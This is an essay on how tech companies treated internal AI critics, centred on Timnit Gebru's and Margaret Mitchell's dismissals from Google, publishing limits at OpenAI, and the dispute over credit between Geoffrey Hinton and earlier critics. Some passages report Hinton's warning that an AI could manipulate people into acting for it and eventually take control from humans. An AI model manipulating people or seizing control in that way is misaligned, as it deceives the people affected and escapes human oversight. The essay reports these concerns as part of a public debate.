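The claim that language models understand nothing was controversial, and it has become harder to defend as models have become much more capable. The warnings about biased data and misplaced trust do not depend on that claim, because readers can believe a well-written false statement whether or not the model understands it.

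### From the order to withdraw to Gebru's departure

Gebru says that she told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that she sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. She told MIT Technology Review that these included people who built large language models and people likely to disagree with her. Vice reports that the authors submitted the paper for Google's internal review on 7 October 2020 and got approval the next day. They then sent it to a conference on fairness in AI.

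On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru asked who had objected and what she could change. By her account, Google would not tell her who had written the criticisms, and her manager could only read them to her from a confidential document. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

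Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google identified everyone Kacholia and Dean had consulted and disclosed their exact feedback. Otherwise, she would work out a date to leave the company. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI research group and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints this second message, in which she described the order to retract, complained that only about 14% of the group's recent hires were women, and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them. She suggested that they look for ways to pressure Google from outside.

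On 2 December, Gebru was driving across the country to visit her mother when one of her staff texted her that Kacholia had told the team Google had accepted Gebru's resignation. The company had already cut off her work account. In a note to her personal address, Kacholia wrote that Google could not meet Gebru's conditions and that the resignation should take effect immediately. According to VentureBeat, Google said it was acting immediately because her email to the mailing list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

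### The disputed points

Dean told staff that Gebru had said she would leave if Google did not meet her demands, and that he respected "her decision to resign". Gebru replied on Twitter, as Information Age reported, that she had not resigned and had promised to respond after her holiday. These accounts are closer than they sound. In both of them Gebru raises the possibility of leaving, and in neither does she set a date. Google set the date, and it justified the haste by her conduct, which is how an employer explains a dismissal. Her own manager, Samy Bengio, did not know of any resignation. "Fired" therefore seems the more accurate word, although Gebru had put her departure up for discussion. (California's law on resignations, which Vice thinks supports her, is a separate matter.)

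Google and its critics also disagree about whether Google applied its usual rules. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for reviewers' feedback. A group of Google employees answered with data showing that most internal approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly.

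The 41% figure comes from Gebru's supporters and shows only that late approval was common. A company may reasonably take a second look at a paper that its reviewers rushed through, but this second look was odd. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru asked colleagues whether they had ever heard of someone getting feedback on a paper through a confidential document to human resources.

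Dean's main objection to the paper itself was its literature review. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research showing much greater efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. Bender gave the draft to a journalist, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that it had 128 references. The draft did mention efforts to shrink models, cut their computing costs and measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. Julien Cornebise of University College London, who had also seen a draft, called it "very solid and well-researched", according to Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020).

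Dean's criticism about energy had merit. Google researchers, including Dean, later calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was far too high for the way the company had trained that model. The published paper discusses efficient models and tools for measuring energy use, but the authors were still revising it in January 2021, so it can't establish what the draft left out. Even if all of Dean's criticisms were correct, they were better reasons to revise the paper than to withdraw it. Authors usually deal with missing research by adding it, Bender said she was open to suggestions, and the conference had its own reviewers.

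### The petition and Mitchell's dismissal

Google employees started a petition that called Gebru's treatment "unprecedented research censorship" and asked the company's leaders to explain why they had rejected the paper. More than 1,400 staff and 1,900 outsiders had signed by 4 December, and more than 2,600 staff and 4,300 outsiders by 15 December. Few disputes over an academic paper attract thousands of signatures, though the staff who signed were a small minority of the more than 130,000 people employed by Google's parent company.

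Besides an explanation, the Ethical AI team wanted Google to bring Gebru back in a more senior role. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reports that the team also wanted Kacholia removed from its chain of command. Google did not reinstate Gebru. Two employees resigned over the affair in early 2021. One was David Baker, an engineering director who had worked at Google for 16 years. He wrote in a letter that Gebru's firing had "extinguished" his desire to stay (Daws, 2021).

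In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its computer network after she had reportedly used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, described the lockout as a possible prelude to firing her. Google fired her on 19 February, only three months after the uproar over Gebru (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*).

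Google said it fired Mitchell because she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, because an employee who wants to show that her company has mistreated a colleague needs documents that usually belong to the company. To judge whether the security breach was the real reason, an outsider would have to know how Google treated other people who moved files but had not criticised it.

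In February, Google had meanwhile placed the team's remaining members under Marian Croak, a Black vice president who had managed the reliability of its websites and services. They no longer reported to Bengio, whom Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally. Bengio resigned on 6 April. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports that his farewell email mentioned his next challenge but neither woman, so his reasons for leaving can only be inferred. Within about four months, Google had lost both leaders of its best-known ethics team and the manager who had protected them.

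The conference published the paper in March 2021 anyway. It lists Gebru under Black in AI, a group she co-founded, and its last author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The other three Google authors are not listed. These researchers lost credit for the paper because of Google's order, which also made the paper far better known. Bender said the company could have promoted the work or kept quiet. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google two years later and warned about AI, many people compared his reception with Gebru's.

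### What Google changed

On the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean wrote in a memo to staff about Gebru's departure that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity". SouthGATV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* reports that he also promised to clarify how the company handled sensitive research. Gebru responded that Google had fired her for asking for things and was now agreeing to some of them after a three-month investigation.

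At a staff meeting the same day, Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He assigned Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify it. Ghahramani told staff that they needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports on a recording of the meeting. According to ARY News, another executive said that a first change would come by the end of June and that most papers would need no extra vetting.

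So the warning, or at least the dispute over it, had some influence on how Google reviewed papers. Clearer rules would have prevented the argument over the two-week deadline, but would not have helped much with a vice president's order to withdraw a paper that reviewers had already approved. Dean continued to defend that order, but his staff were less convinced. In an internal poll, his approval rating on diversity and inclusion fell by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%.

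A Google spokesman told Bloomberg that the company had hundreds of people working on responsible AI, who had published more than 200 papers in the previous year. Dean had also said that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her co-authors. These figures rule out a general ban on ethics research, but they are weaker evidence of how Google treated papers that criticised technology it earned money from. Gebru said that public relations and policy staff had watered down her team's results before.

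### Later complaints about OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after six years leading its policy research and then advising its leaders on preparing for highly capable AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gives limits on publishing as one of several reasons. People reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped to write the company's policies, but the limits had "become too much" for him. He also wanted to be more independent, and felt he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they should do.

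Brundage named no paper that OpenAI had blocked and no finding that it disliked, so the Obsolete Newsletter went further than he did when it concluded that OpenAI "was policing his publications too harshly". Sending each draft to six busy departments can slow researchers down even if the company does not want to hide anything. OpenAI also offered to support Brundage's work outside the company. In his farewell message, he told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns, which suggests he did not think OpenAI had punished him for doing so.

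Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left the company in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* repeats an account from *WIRED*, whose sources said his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The sources also said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also build solutions to the problems it raises.

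Kwon's position is defensible for a company, but it would delay the most worrying findings longest. If an economist found that chatbots were replacing junior translators, nobody at OpenAI would have a solution. If the paper had to wait for one, translators' unions and governments would hear about the problem late or from somebody else. Meanwhile, the company could go on publishing research that is sound and convenient. Cunningham had co-authored a study of how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, the AI-testing organisation where he went to work. A company's papers can each be accurate and still mislead as a collection. However, the public evidence about OpenAI's economic research is mostly second-hand and much thinner than the evidence about Google.

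### Telling quality control from suppression

A reviewer's requests are a better guide to a review's purpose than the reviewer's motives, because a reviewer can sincerely think a paper is weak and also be glad to have a reason to stop it. If the authors can see the objection, answer it and then publish, the review probably works as quality control, even when it is slow and annoying. In Gebru's case, Google gave the authors an order before it gave them a chance to revise, and nobody engaged with her six pages of answers. Removing the Google names, one of the options Google offered, would have protected the company's reputation but left any errors in the paper for readers to find. Google is entitled to decide what appears under its name, but that is a different aim from the rigour Dean described when he said that its reviews should rival those of academic journals.

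Another test is whether a company would make the same demand of a flattering paper. If a Google team had written that language models were becoming cleaner and fairer, and had left out half of the critical literature, Le Roux's experience suggests that a vice president would not have told them to withdraw the paper in a week. This is weak evidence because it comes from one researcher, and only Google has the review files that would settle the question.

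Edits to wording are easier to judge, because anyone who has both versions can compare them. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had co-written a paper showing that language models can reveal personal information from their training data. In February 2021 he emailed colleagues about changes that the company's lawyers had required. By his account, the lawyers had replaced "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", and had removed references to Google's technology. Google denied that the lawyers were trying to control the tone and said that the researchers had used some legal terms inaccurately. That might explain a change to a word like "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it does not explain the change to "concerns" well.

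These comparisons leave out the papers that researchers never write. An employee who has watched Google dismiss the leaders of its ethics team may choose a safer subject. Bender worried about this chilling effect in 2020. As a tenured professor, she could give a journalist the draft paper under her own name, but she withheld the names of her Google co-authors for fear of repercussions.

Companies have since sought similar control over people they do not employ. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a large say in what outside evaluators of their models could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators and that OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential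 information. Some cuts are surely necessary, but readers who see only the approved version can't tell whether a company removed something to keep a secret or to protect a product launch. It would help if evaluators could at least state where a company made cuts and whether they agreed.

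## Who gets the credit: Geoffrey Hinton and Google's earlier critics

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and had worked there for about ten years. In 2019 he, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had received the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. Within days, people who had criticised Google from the inside years earlier were asking why he had not supported them.

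### What Hinton warned about, and why he left

Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) summarises Hinton's fears. In the short run, he expected realistic fake images to leave people unsure what was true. Later, AI might eliminate jobs, and even humanity, if it learned to read and write code without human help. He had come to the last of these fears recently. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and now thought they were very close to doing so.

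At a conference on 3 May, Hinton explained how a program without a body could do so much damage. It would have learned how to manipulate people by reading Machiavelli and every novel ever written, and it could persuade them to pull the levers it couldn't reach. He had no solution and was not sure one existed, according to O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*.

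Hinton objected to the first published account of why he left Google. Metz (2023) wrote in the *New York Times* article *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Hinton replied on Twitter the same day that the article implied he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly." He told MIT Technology Review that he could not speak that freely while Google was paying him.

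Hinton felt that his job restricted what he could say, but he had no grievance about how Google had behaved. He did worry about where competition was taking the company. Fortune (2023) repeats his view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine.

Hinton told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". He was not a whistleblower by Near and Miceli's definition, because he disclosed no illegitimate practice at Google. He was an unusually well-informed public advocate who had just left his industry job.

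### The complaint and Hinton's reply

The dispute began on 2 May, when Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) mentioned that Google had forced out Timnit Gebru and asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind such whistleblowers. Hinton answered that they had "rather different concerns" from his. He thought it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and said their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

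Meredith Whittaker responded within days. She had helped organise Google's staff against Project Maven, the Pentagon drone contract, and left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but the company says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews a "redemption tour" by someone who had not shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking real risks much earlier in their careers. She said she had not seen him at any staff protests or heard him object when the company hired what she called a union-busting firm.

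Whittaker also objected to the word "existentially", which Hinton used to mean a threat to humanity's survival. She replied that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them, such as Black people, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and that none of these harms threatened a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI start-ups. (O'Brien confirms at least one investment, in the AI company Cohere.) She agreed that leaving first was easier but doubted that it was more effective, because employees who are still at the company can jointly refuse to do the work. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

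Mitchell's criticism was similar. She told the Associated Press that she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She considered it a privilege to be able to skip over discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women to worry about something further off.

Hinton explained himself more fully that August. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and chose not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He still thought digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias, but this time he added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

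Whittaker and Mitchell made their complaint in interviews and never set it out as an argument. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The earlier critics warned first and paid for it.
2. Their warnings overlap with Hinton's.
3. His warning received far more attention.
4. Status, gender or race explains the difference in attention.
5. Hinton owed them support at the time, or acknowledgement later.

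A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, Hinton might have owed his colleagues support even if their warnings had nothing in common with his, because Whittaker's point about solidarity is about whether employees can safely raise concerns of any kind.

### Who warned first, and about what

The earlier critics warned first about the harms they studied, and they suffered for it. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs, and Gebru also faced a wave of online harassment, according to The Daily Dot. Hinton gave up a Google salary at an age when most people have already retired. But nobody at Google was early to fear machines that outthink people, since the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about such machines in 1965.

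Some of Hinton's fears overlap with the earlier warnings more than others. The Daily Dot quotes a Twitter user who said that Hinton's concerns were "the very same" ones that had led to Gebru's team being silenced, which is fair for some of them. "Stochastic Parrots" warned about misplaced trust in fluent text and said that extremists could use language models to mass-produce propaganda. Hinton's fear that the public will no longer know what is true is closely related. Both sides also worried about competition: in 2022, a year before Hinton publicly raised concerns about Google and Microsoft, Gebru and Mitchell wrote that companies were racing to deploy ever larger models without enough guardrails.

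Gebru and Mitchell, however, rejected the premise of Hinton's main warning. In the same 2022 article, which AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022) summarises, they objected to companies promoting the idea that AI has real "reasoning and comprehension abilities". They said it has none, and that companies profit from people believing it does. Hinton thinks the machines understand a great deal and will soon understand more than we do. Crediting Gebru with warning of an AI takeover before Hinton did therefore attributes to her a view that she considers marketing.

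Media coverage did not always include this disagreement. After Hinton said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI systems have experiences and make decisions in the same sense as people, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the interviewer should have pressed him with the "stochastic parrots" view (*What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*). Models have since become far more capable, which favours Hinton on reasoning but does not show that they will try to take control.

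In an interview with PBS, Hinton listed fake news, political polarisation and unemployment as risks. He said that many other people talked about those and about bias, and that he wanted to talk about a different one. "Rather different concerns" therefore accurately describes the warning he most wanted to give, though not everything he said that week.

### How much attention each side received

Hinton appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* and on CNN on the same day. Royle (2023) reports in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* that within two days the White House and Elon Musk had asked for his advice. His standing has grown since. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and in 2025 TechSpot covered his estimate that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of eventually taking control from humans.

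Gebru also received recognition. Thousands of people signed a petition for her in 2020. A week after she lost her job, she took part in workshops at the largest annual AI research conference, where the community she had helped to build came to support her, according to MIT Technology Review. She founded a research institute, which Fortune (2022) covered. *TIME* put her on its 2022 list of the 100 most influential people, with a tribute by Safiya Noble, who had written a book on racism in search engines. Three weeks after Hinton's announcement, Fortune (2023) named her among those calling for urgent regulation. Mitchell went to work on AI ethics at the company Hugging Face, and the Associated Press asked her to respond to Hinton within two days of his announcement.

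Other bias researchers also reached powerful people. Joy Buolamwini had worked with Gebru on a study that found face-recognition systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8%. In summer 2023 she talked with President Biden about a wrongful arrest and the use of face scans at airports.

These examples are not a full count of the coverage, but it seems safe to say that Hinton got more attention in one week than Gebru or Mitchell had in any week before it. Journalists covered Hinton mostly for his predictions. They covered Gebru largely because of her dispute with Google, and an article about whether she had resigned or been dismissed might give her findings only two paragraphs. Tapper's slip fits this pattern, because he knew that Google had forced out a critic named Timnit Gebru but not that she was a woman.

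### The Matthew effect, the Matilda effect and testimonial injustice

Sociologists have studied unequal credit among scientists for more than half a century. Robert Merton's 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* used Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that famous scientists get too much credit for their contributions, and unknown scientists too little for comparable ones. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which people who have much receive more and people who have little lose even that. He found it mainly when a famous scientist and an obscure one wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately.

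The laureates' testimony is persuasive because they were admitting to an unfair advantage. One physicist remembered being irritated, before he was famous, when others got the credit for ideas he had also had. He now suspected he was getting credit for things other people had worked out. Hinton's remarks about fake content and corporate competition fit this pattern well, but his warning about a takeover does not, since Merton was describing people who had the same idea.

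Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, pointed out that most people who cited Merton remembered only the half of the verse about those who have. She named the other half, as it applies to women, the Matilda effect, after Matilda Gage, an American suffragist who described it in the nineteenth century and later experienced it herself. The effect is the tendency to overlook women scientists or deny them credit. In 1905, for example, Nettie Stevens and a male scientist at Columbia University both discovered that chromosomes determine sex, but textbooks credit him. Lise Meitner worked with Otto Hahn for decades and realised in 1939 that they had split the atom, but Hahn alone received the Nobel Prize.

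Rossiter chose cases in which women had lost credit, so they can't show how often this happens. She recognized the difficulty, remarking that without some scale for how well known a scientist ought to be, it is hard to know how outraged to feel when people forget one. She also noticed that prizes such as "woman of the year", which Meitner received, often went to women whom the main prize committees had passed over. Gebru's place on the *TIME* list was not that kind of consolation prize, because men and women competed for it.

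The philosopher Miranda Fricker focuses more on belief than on credit. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she defines testimonial injustice as a listener giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. An honest mistake about someone's reliability does not count. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Fricker also describes a form in which people don't ask for a person's view because of who she is.

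Fricker's idea fits Google's conduct imperfectly. Jeff Dean said that Gebru's paper "surveyed valid concerns", though he faulted its literature review. If he meant it, Google's managers believed much of the warning and still did not want it published under the company's name, which is a different wrong from disbelieving it and may be a worse one.

Whittaker's criticism of the public is closer to what Fricker had in mind. Whittaker said that women, and particularly women who aren't white, had raised the earliest and most specific concerns, and that people had waited to hear them from "the father". For Fricker, it would matter whether listeners had doubted the women or had only been too impressed by Hinton, since she does not generally treat giving someone too much credibility as a testimonial injustice. The philosopher José Medina disagrees, arguing that credibility is partly comparative,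 so giving one speaker too much can leave others with too little. Talk shows give his view some support, since a producer with room for only one guest has to choose one speaker over the others.

### Experiments on who gets a hearing

The best evidence on fame comes from an experiment in which everyone judged the same paper. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and collected 534 reports. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no author name.

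The main comparison covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so nobody had agreed to take part because of a name. When the manuscript carried Inoua's name, 65% of them recommended rejecting it, compared with 48% when it carried no name and 23% when it carried Smith's. Smith's fame therefore helped the paper somewhat more than Inoua's obscurity hurt it. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the paper's conclusions were better supported, although the text was the same.

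This result suggests that if Hinton and a junior researcher had each published the same page about fake news, readers would have thought Hinton's better argued. The effect might well be larger among television viewers, who have less time and expertise than reviewers. But we can learn little from the result about the takeover warning, which had different content. The experiment also used only one paper and one pair of names. Inoua's name is unfamiliar to many American and European economists, and some reviewers may have guessed that he came from Africa. The experiment can't separate the effect of that guess from the effect of his obscurity.

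Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua were milder than those who first saw his name on the manuscript. Researchers who seek out work by little-known critics may likewise be a friendlier audience than the general public, which would make a warning look better received than it was.

Fame and institutional prestige seem to have different effects on how work is judged. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate abstracts that varied by the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence of bias. However, *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 overview, cites a computing conference where reviewers who could see names were more likely to accept papers by famous authors and papers from top universities and companies. This evidence suggests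 that working at Google would help a critic less than being famous there.

Smithsonian Magazine describes a 2013 experiment, *The Matilda Effect in Science Communication*, in which 243 young communication scholars rated conference abstracts with the authors' names switched around. Both men and women judged research stronger when it appeared to come from a man, and the gap was widest on topics that people associate with men. AI is presumably such a topic, so the result probably applies to a technical paper on language models, though it is harder to say whether it applies to a resignation.

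*The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018), by Elizabeth McClean and colleagues, distinguishes promotive voice (suggesting improvements) from prohibitive voice (pointing out problems). In a field study of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, men who offered ideas gained status among their teammates and were more likely to emerge as leaders, while women who offered ideas did not benefit in these ways. An experiment in which people listened to either "Eric" or "Erica" speak up in a sales meeting gave a similar result.

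This supports Whittaker less than it first appears to, because pointing out problems did not raise the status of men or women, and warnings about AI almost always point out problems. The gender gap that McClean and colleagues measured would apply more directly to a researcher who proposes a better way to document training data, as Gebru and her co-authors also did. Both studies also concern standing within a small group, so they provide little evidence about which critic a newspaper will put on its front page.

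Managers dislike being challenged, whoever does it. Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) compared challenging voice, which seeks to change accepted practice, with supportive voice, which defends it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* describes its three studies. In the first, data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors linked challenging voice to worse performance ratings. Poor performers might simply complain more, so Burris then had 45 business students and professionals read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. A third study, of 51 four-person student teams planning supplies for a chain of bookshops, had similar results.

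Burris's research helps explain what happened inside Google. Gebru challenged the company's products, hiring and review process within a few weeks. Hinton challenged the direction of the industry while praising Google, and by then he no longer had a manager. Good relations with a boss may offer little protection to an employee who raises objections. Charlice Hurst and colleagues expected leaders to be more receptive to objections from employees they felt close to, but found that they were not, according to the University of Notre Dame. Dean had helped Gebru win a promotion only months before he defended the order to withdraw her paper.

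### Other explanations for the gap

Timing probably explains much of the difference. In 2020 few people outside the field had used a large language model, and a warning about one sounded like a technical dispute. By May 2023 ChatGPT had been public for five months. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* remarks that sounding the alarm about AI had become a popular pastime for figures as different as Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger. With that much public interest, a warning from Gebru would have reached more people too.

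The content of the warnings also mattered. A claim that machines may kill everyone is more startling than a claim that they repeat prejudices found on Reddit, and it concerns every reader personally.

Bengio's case is a rough test of these explanations. He is a man who shared Hinton's Turing Award, and O'Brien notes that he had voiced concerns for years about unemployment, automated weapons and biased datasets. Those warnings never brought him a week of attention like Hinton's, so fame and gender alone were evidently not enough to make biased data front-page news before ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because Bengio had no job at a technology giant to resign from, and a resignation is itself news. Fame is not strictly necessary either, since Jacob Coxon was little known before his resignation from Anthropic made news in 2026.

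Hinton's admirers would credit his influence first to his scientific authority, and they would be partly right. A listener who can't check an argument about neural networks has good reason to pay attention to someone who helped invent them, especially when he says he regrets part of his life's work, since people usually exaggerate the value of what they have built. But people easily extend authority in one subject to others. Hinton told CNN that he was no expert on regulation, and Gebru had the stronger record on measuring bias in AI systems. Hinton's authority also didn't persuade everyone in his own field. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, who co-invented the architecture behind modern language models, called talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do.

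Authority also overlaps somewhat with the explanations Whittaker prefers. According to Merton, scientists who gain a reputation early get better resources and more credit for later work, which builds their reputation further. If women and Black researchers start with less credit than they deserve, fewer of them will be famous at 75. Listeners who defer to the most eminent person can then reproduce that earlier bias without being prejudiced themselves.

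Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's ethics team, suggested to Rolling Stone that status even affects which dangers people worry about. In her view, those who fear AI-triggered nuclear war are mostly wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to have escaped everyday discrimination. That may explain why Hinton became concerned about extinction before bias, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

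Fame, timing and content can explain most of the gap in public attention. Gender probably contributed too, but these studies don't show how much, and none of them measured the effect of race. Status seems more important to what happened inside Google. A vice president would be unlikely to treat a paper by Hinton the same way.

### What Hinton owed his colleagues

Hinton was about as safe as an employee can be. Google could not have fired a Turing Award winner for a sentence of support without creating a much bigger scandal than the one it already had. Whittaker argues that people in his position have a duty to speak because warnings depend on the safety of those who give them. She says secure people who keep quiet when a company punishes a critic are tacitly endorsing the punishment.

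His explanation is reasonable as far as it goes. An employee who hears conflicting accounts of a dismissal from people he trusts should hesitate before publicly calling it unjust. Senior people also sometimes raise such matters privately. But Google did not deny ordering the paper's withdrawal or keeping the paper's critics anonymous. Hinton could have objected to this treatment of research without taking a view on whether she had resigned. Thousands of his colleagues, most of whom had more to lose, signed a petition that went much further.

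Hinton's May 2023 tweet is harder to defend than his silence in 2020. If conflicting reports were a reason not to comment on how Google had treated Gebru, they were also a reason not to say that Google had acted very responsibly. He may have meant only that the company had been slow to release chatbots to the public, which would match his remark about a "proper steward". But Gebru and Mitchell must have read the tweet as a judgment on a period that included their dismissals.

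Hinton explained that he left Google before speaking out because he could not talk about safety while the company paid him. Gebru and Mitchell had faced the same restriction with far less money and fame, and had spoken anyway. Their decision to speak seems worth acknowledging, whatever one thinks of their views on language models.

### Whether a senior advocate helps, and what fair acknowledgement requires

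A famous ally can help a neglected warning get noticed. Merton noted that the Matthew effect, though unfair to individuals, makes findings more visible. He cited research in which any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, so a well-known name on a paper could determine whether anyone read it. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, it might go unnoticed, but if he put it on, the student would not get enough of the credit.

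Merton also suggested that little-known scientists could pass their ideas to famous ones, who would publish them. Rossiter called this advice cynical. But some employees might gladly accept that arrangement for a warning about a dangerous product. A junior tester who wants a launch delayed may prefer that a laureate call for the delay on television, particularly if she needs to keep her job. It matters that she chooses this, though, and Gebru and Mitchell never had that choice.

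Hinton's fame did little to spread the earlier critics' findings directly, since he was making a different argument and usually referred to people who worked on bias without naming them. It helped more indirectly, as the Associated Press, Fast Company and Rolling Stone all featured the critics in the months after his departure, partly because he had left them out. But they appeared as people responding to Hinton, and part of each interview was about him instead of biased data. It is unknown whether they gained or lost coverage overall.

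When Tapper asked his question, Hinton could have fairly acknowledged the earlier critics in about 20 seconds without weakening his own argument. He could have said that Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors had warned in 2020 about biased training data and about people trusting fluent machines, that they had lost their jobs in the dispute that followed, and that he had said nothing publicly at the time. He could then have added that he considered a takeover the greater danger.

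Such an answer would name specific people and claims, unlike "many other people", without crediting them with a prediction they reject. It would also have come in the widely watched interview, whereas Hinton's more generous words about bias appeared three months later in an article that far fewer people read.

Words may not be enough to shift the credit. Merton's laureates often put a junior colleague's name first on a paper, but one admitted that readers still credited him with all of it. George Whipple did more after he won the 1934 Nobel Prize in Medicine without Frieda Robscheit-Robbins, his research partner of many years. Rossiter reports that he praised her lavishly and shared the prize money with her and two other women who had assisted him. The nearest equivalent for someone in Hinton's position would be to share invitations. When the White House asks him for advice about AI, he could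 recommend that it also hear from the person who measured the error rates.

Journalists have at least as much control over credit as Hinton does. Rossiter blamed some of the distortion on reporters and editors who take the shortcut of using names readers already know. A reporter covering a famous scientist's warning could look for people who gave it earlier and ask them whether they agree, ideally before publication. Some will still work at the company concerned, and treating them fairly may mean leaving their names out.

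## Whether warnings about extinction take attention from warnings about bias

Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Google's earlier critics were less "existentially serious" than his own. He was answering a question about colleagues, but he was also ranking dangers. The critics thought such ranking was itself harmful, and they had explained why a month before he left Google.

### The distraction argument

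In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of "powerful digital minds" and cited "Stochastic Parrots". Within days, that paper's four listed authors, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that such talk steers discussion towards imaginary machines and away from people AI already harms, such as workers traumatised by filtering a model's output and artists whose work companies have taken. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. They also thought describing software as a mind lets its builders escape responsibility.

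Gebru and colleagues overstated one point when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the spread of synthetic media. The letter proposed watermarking such media, and they agreed with that proposal.

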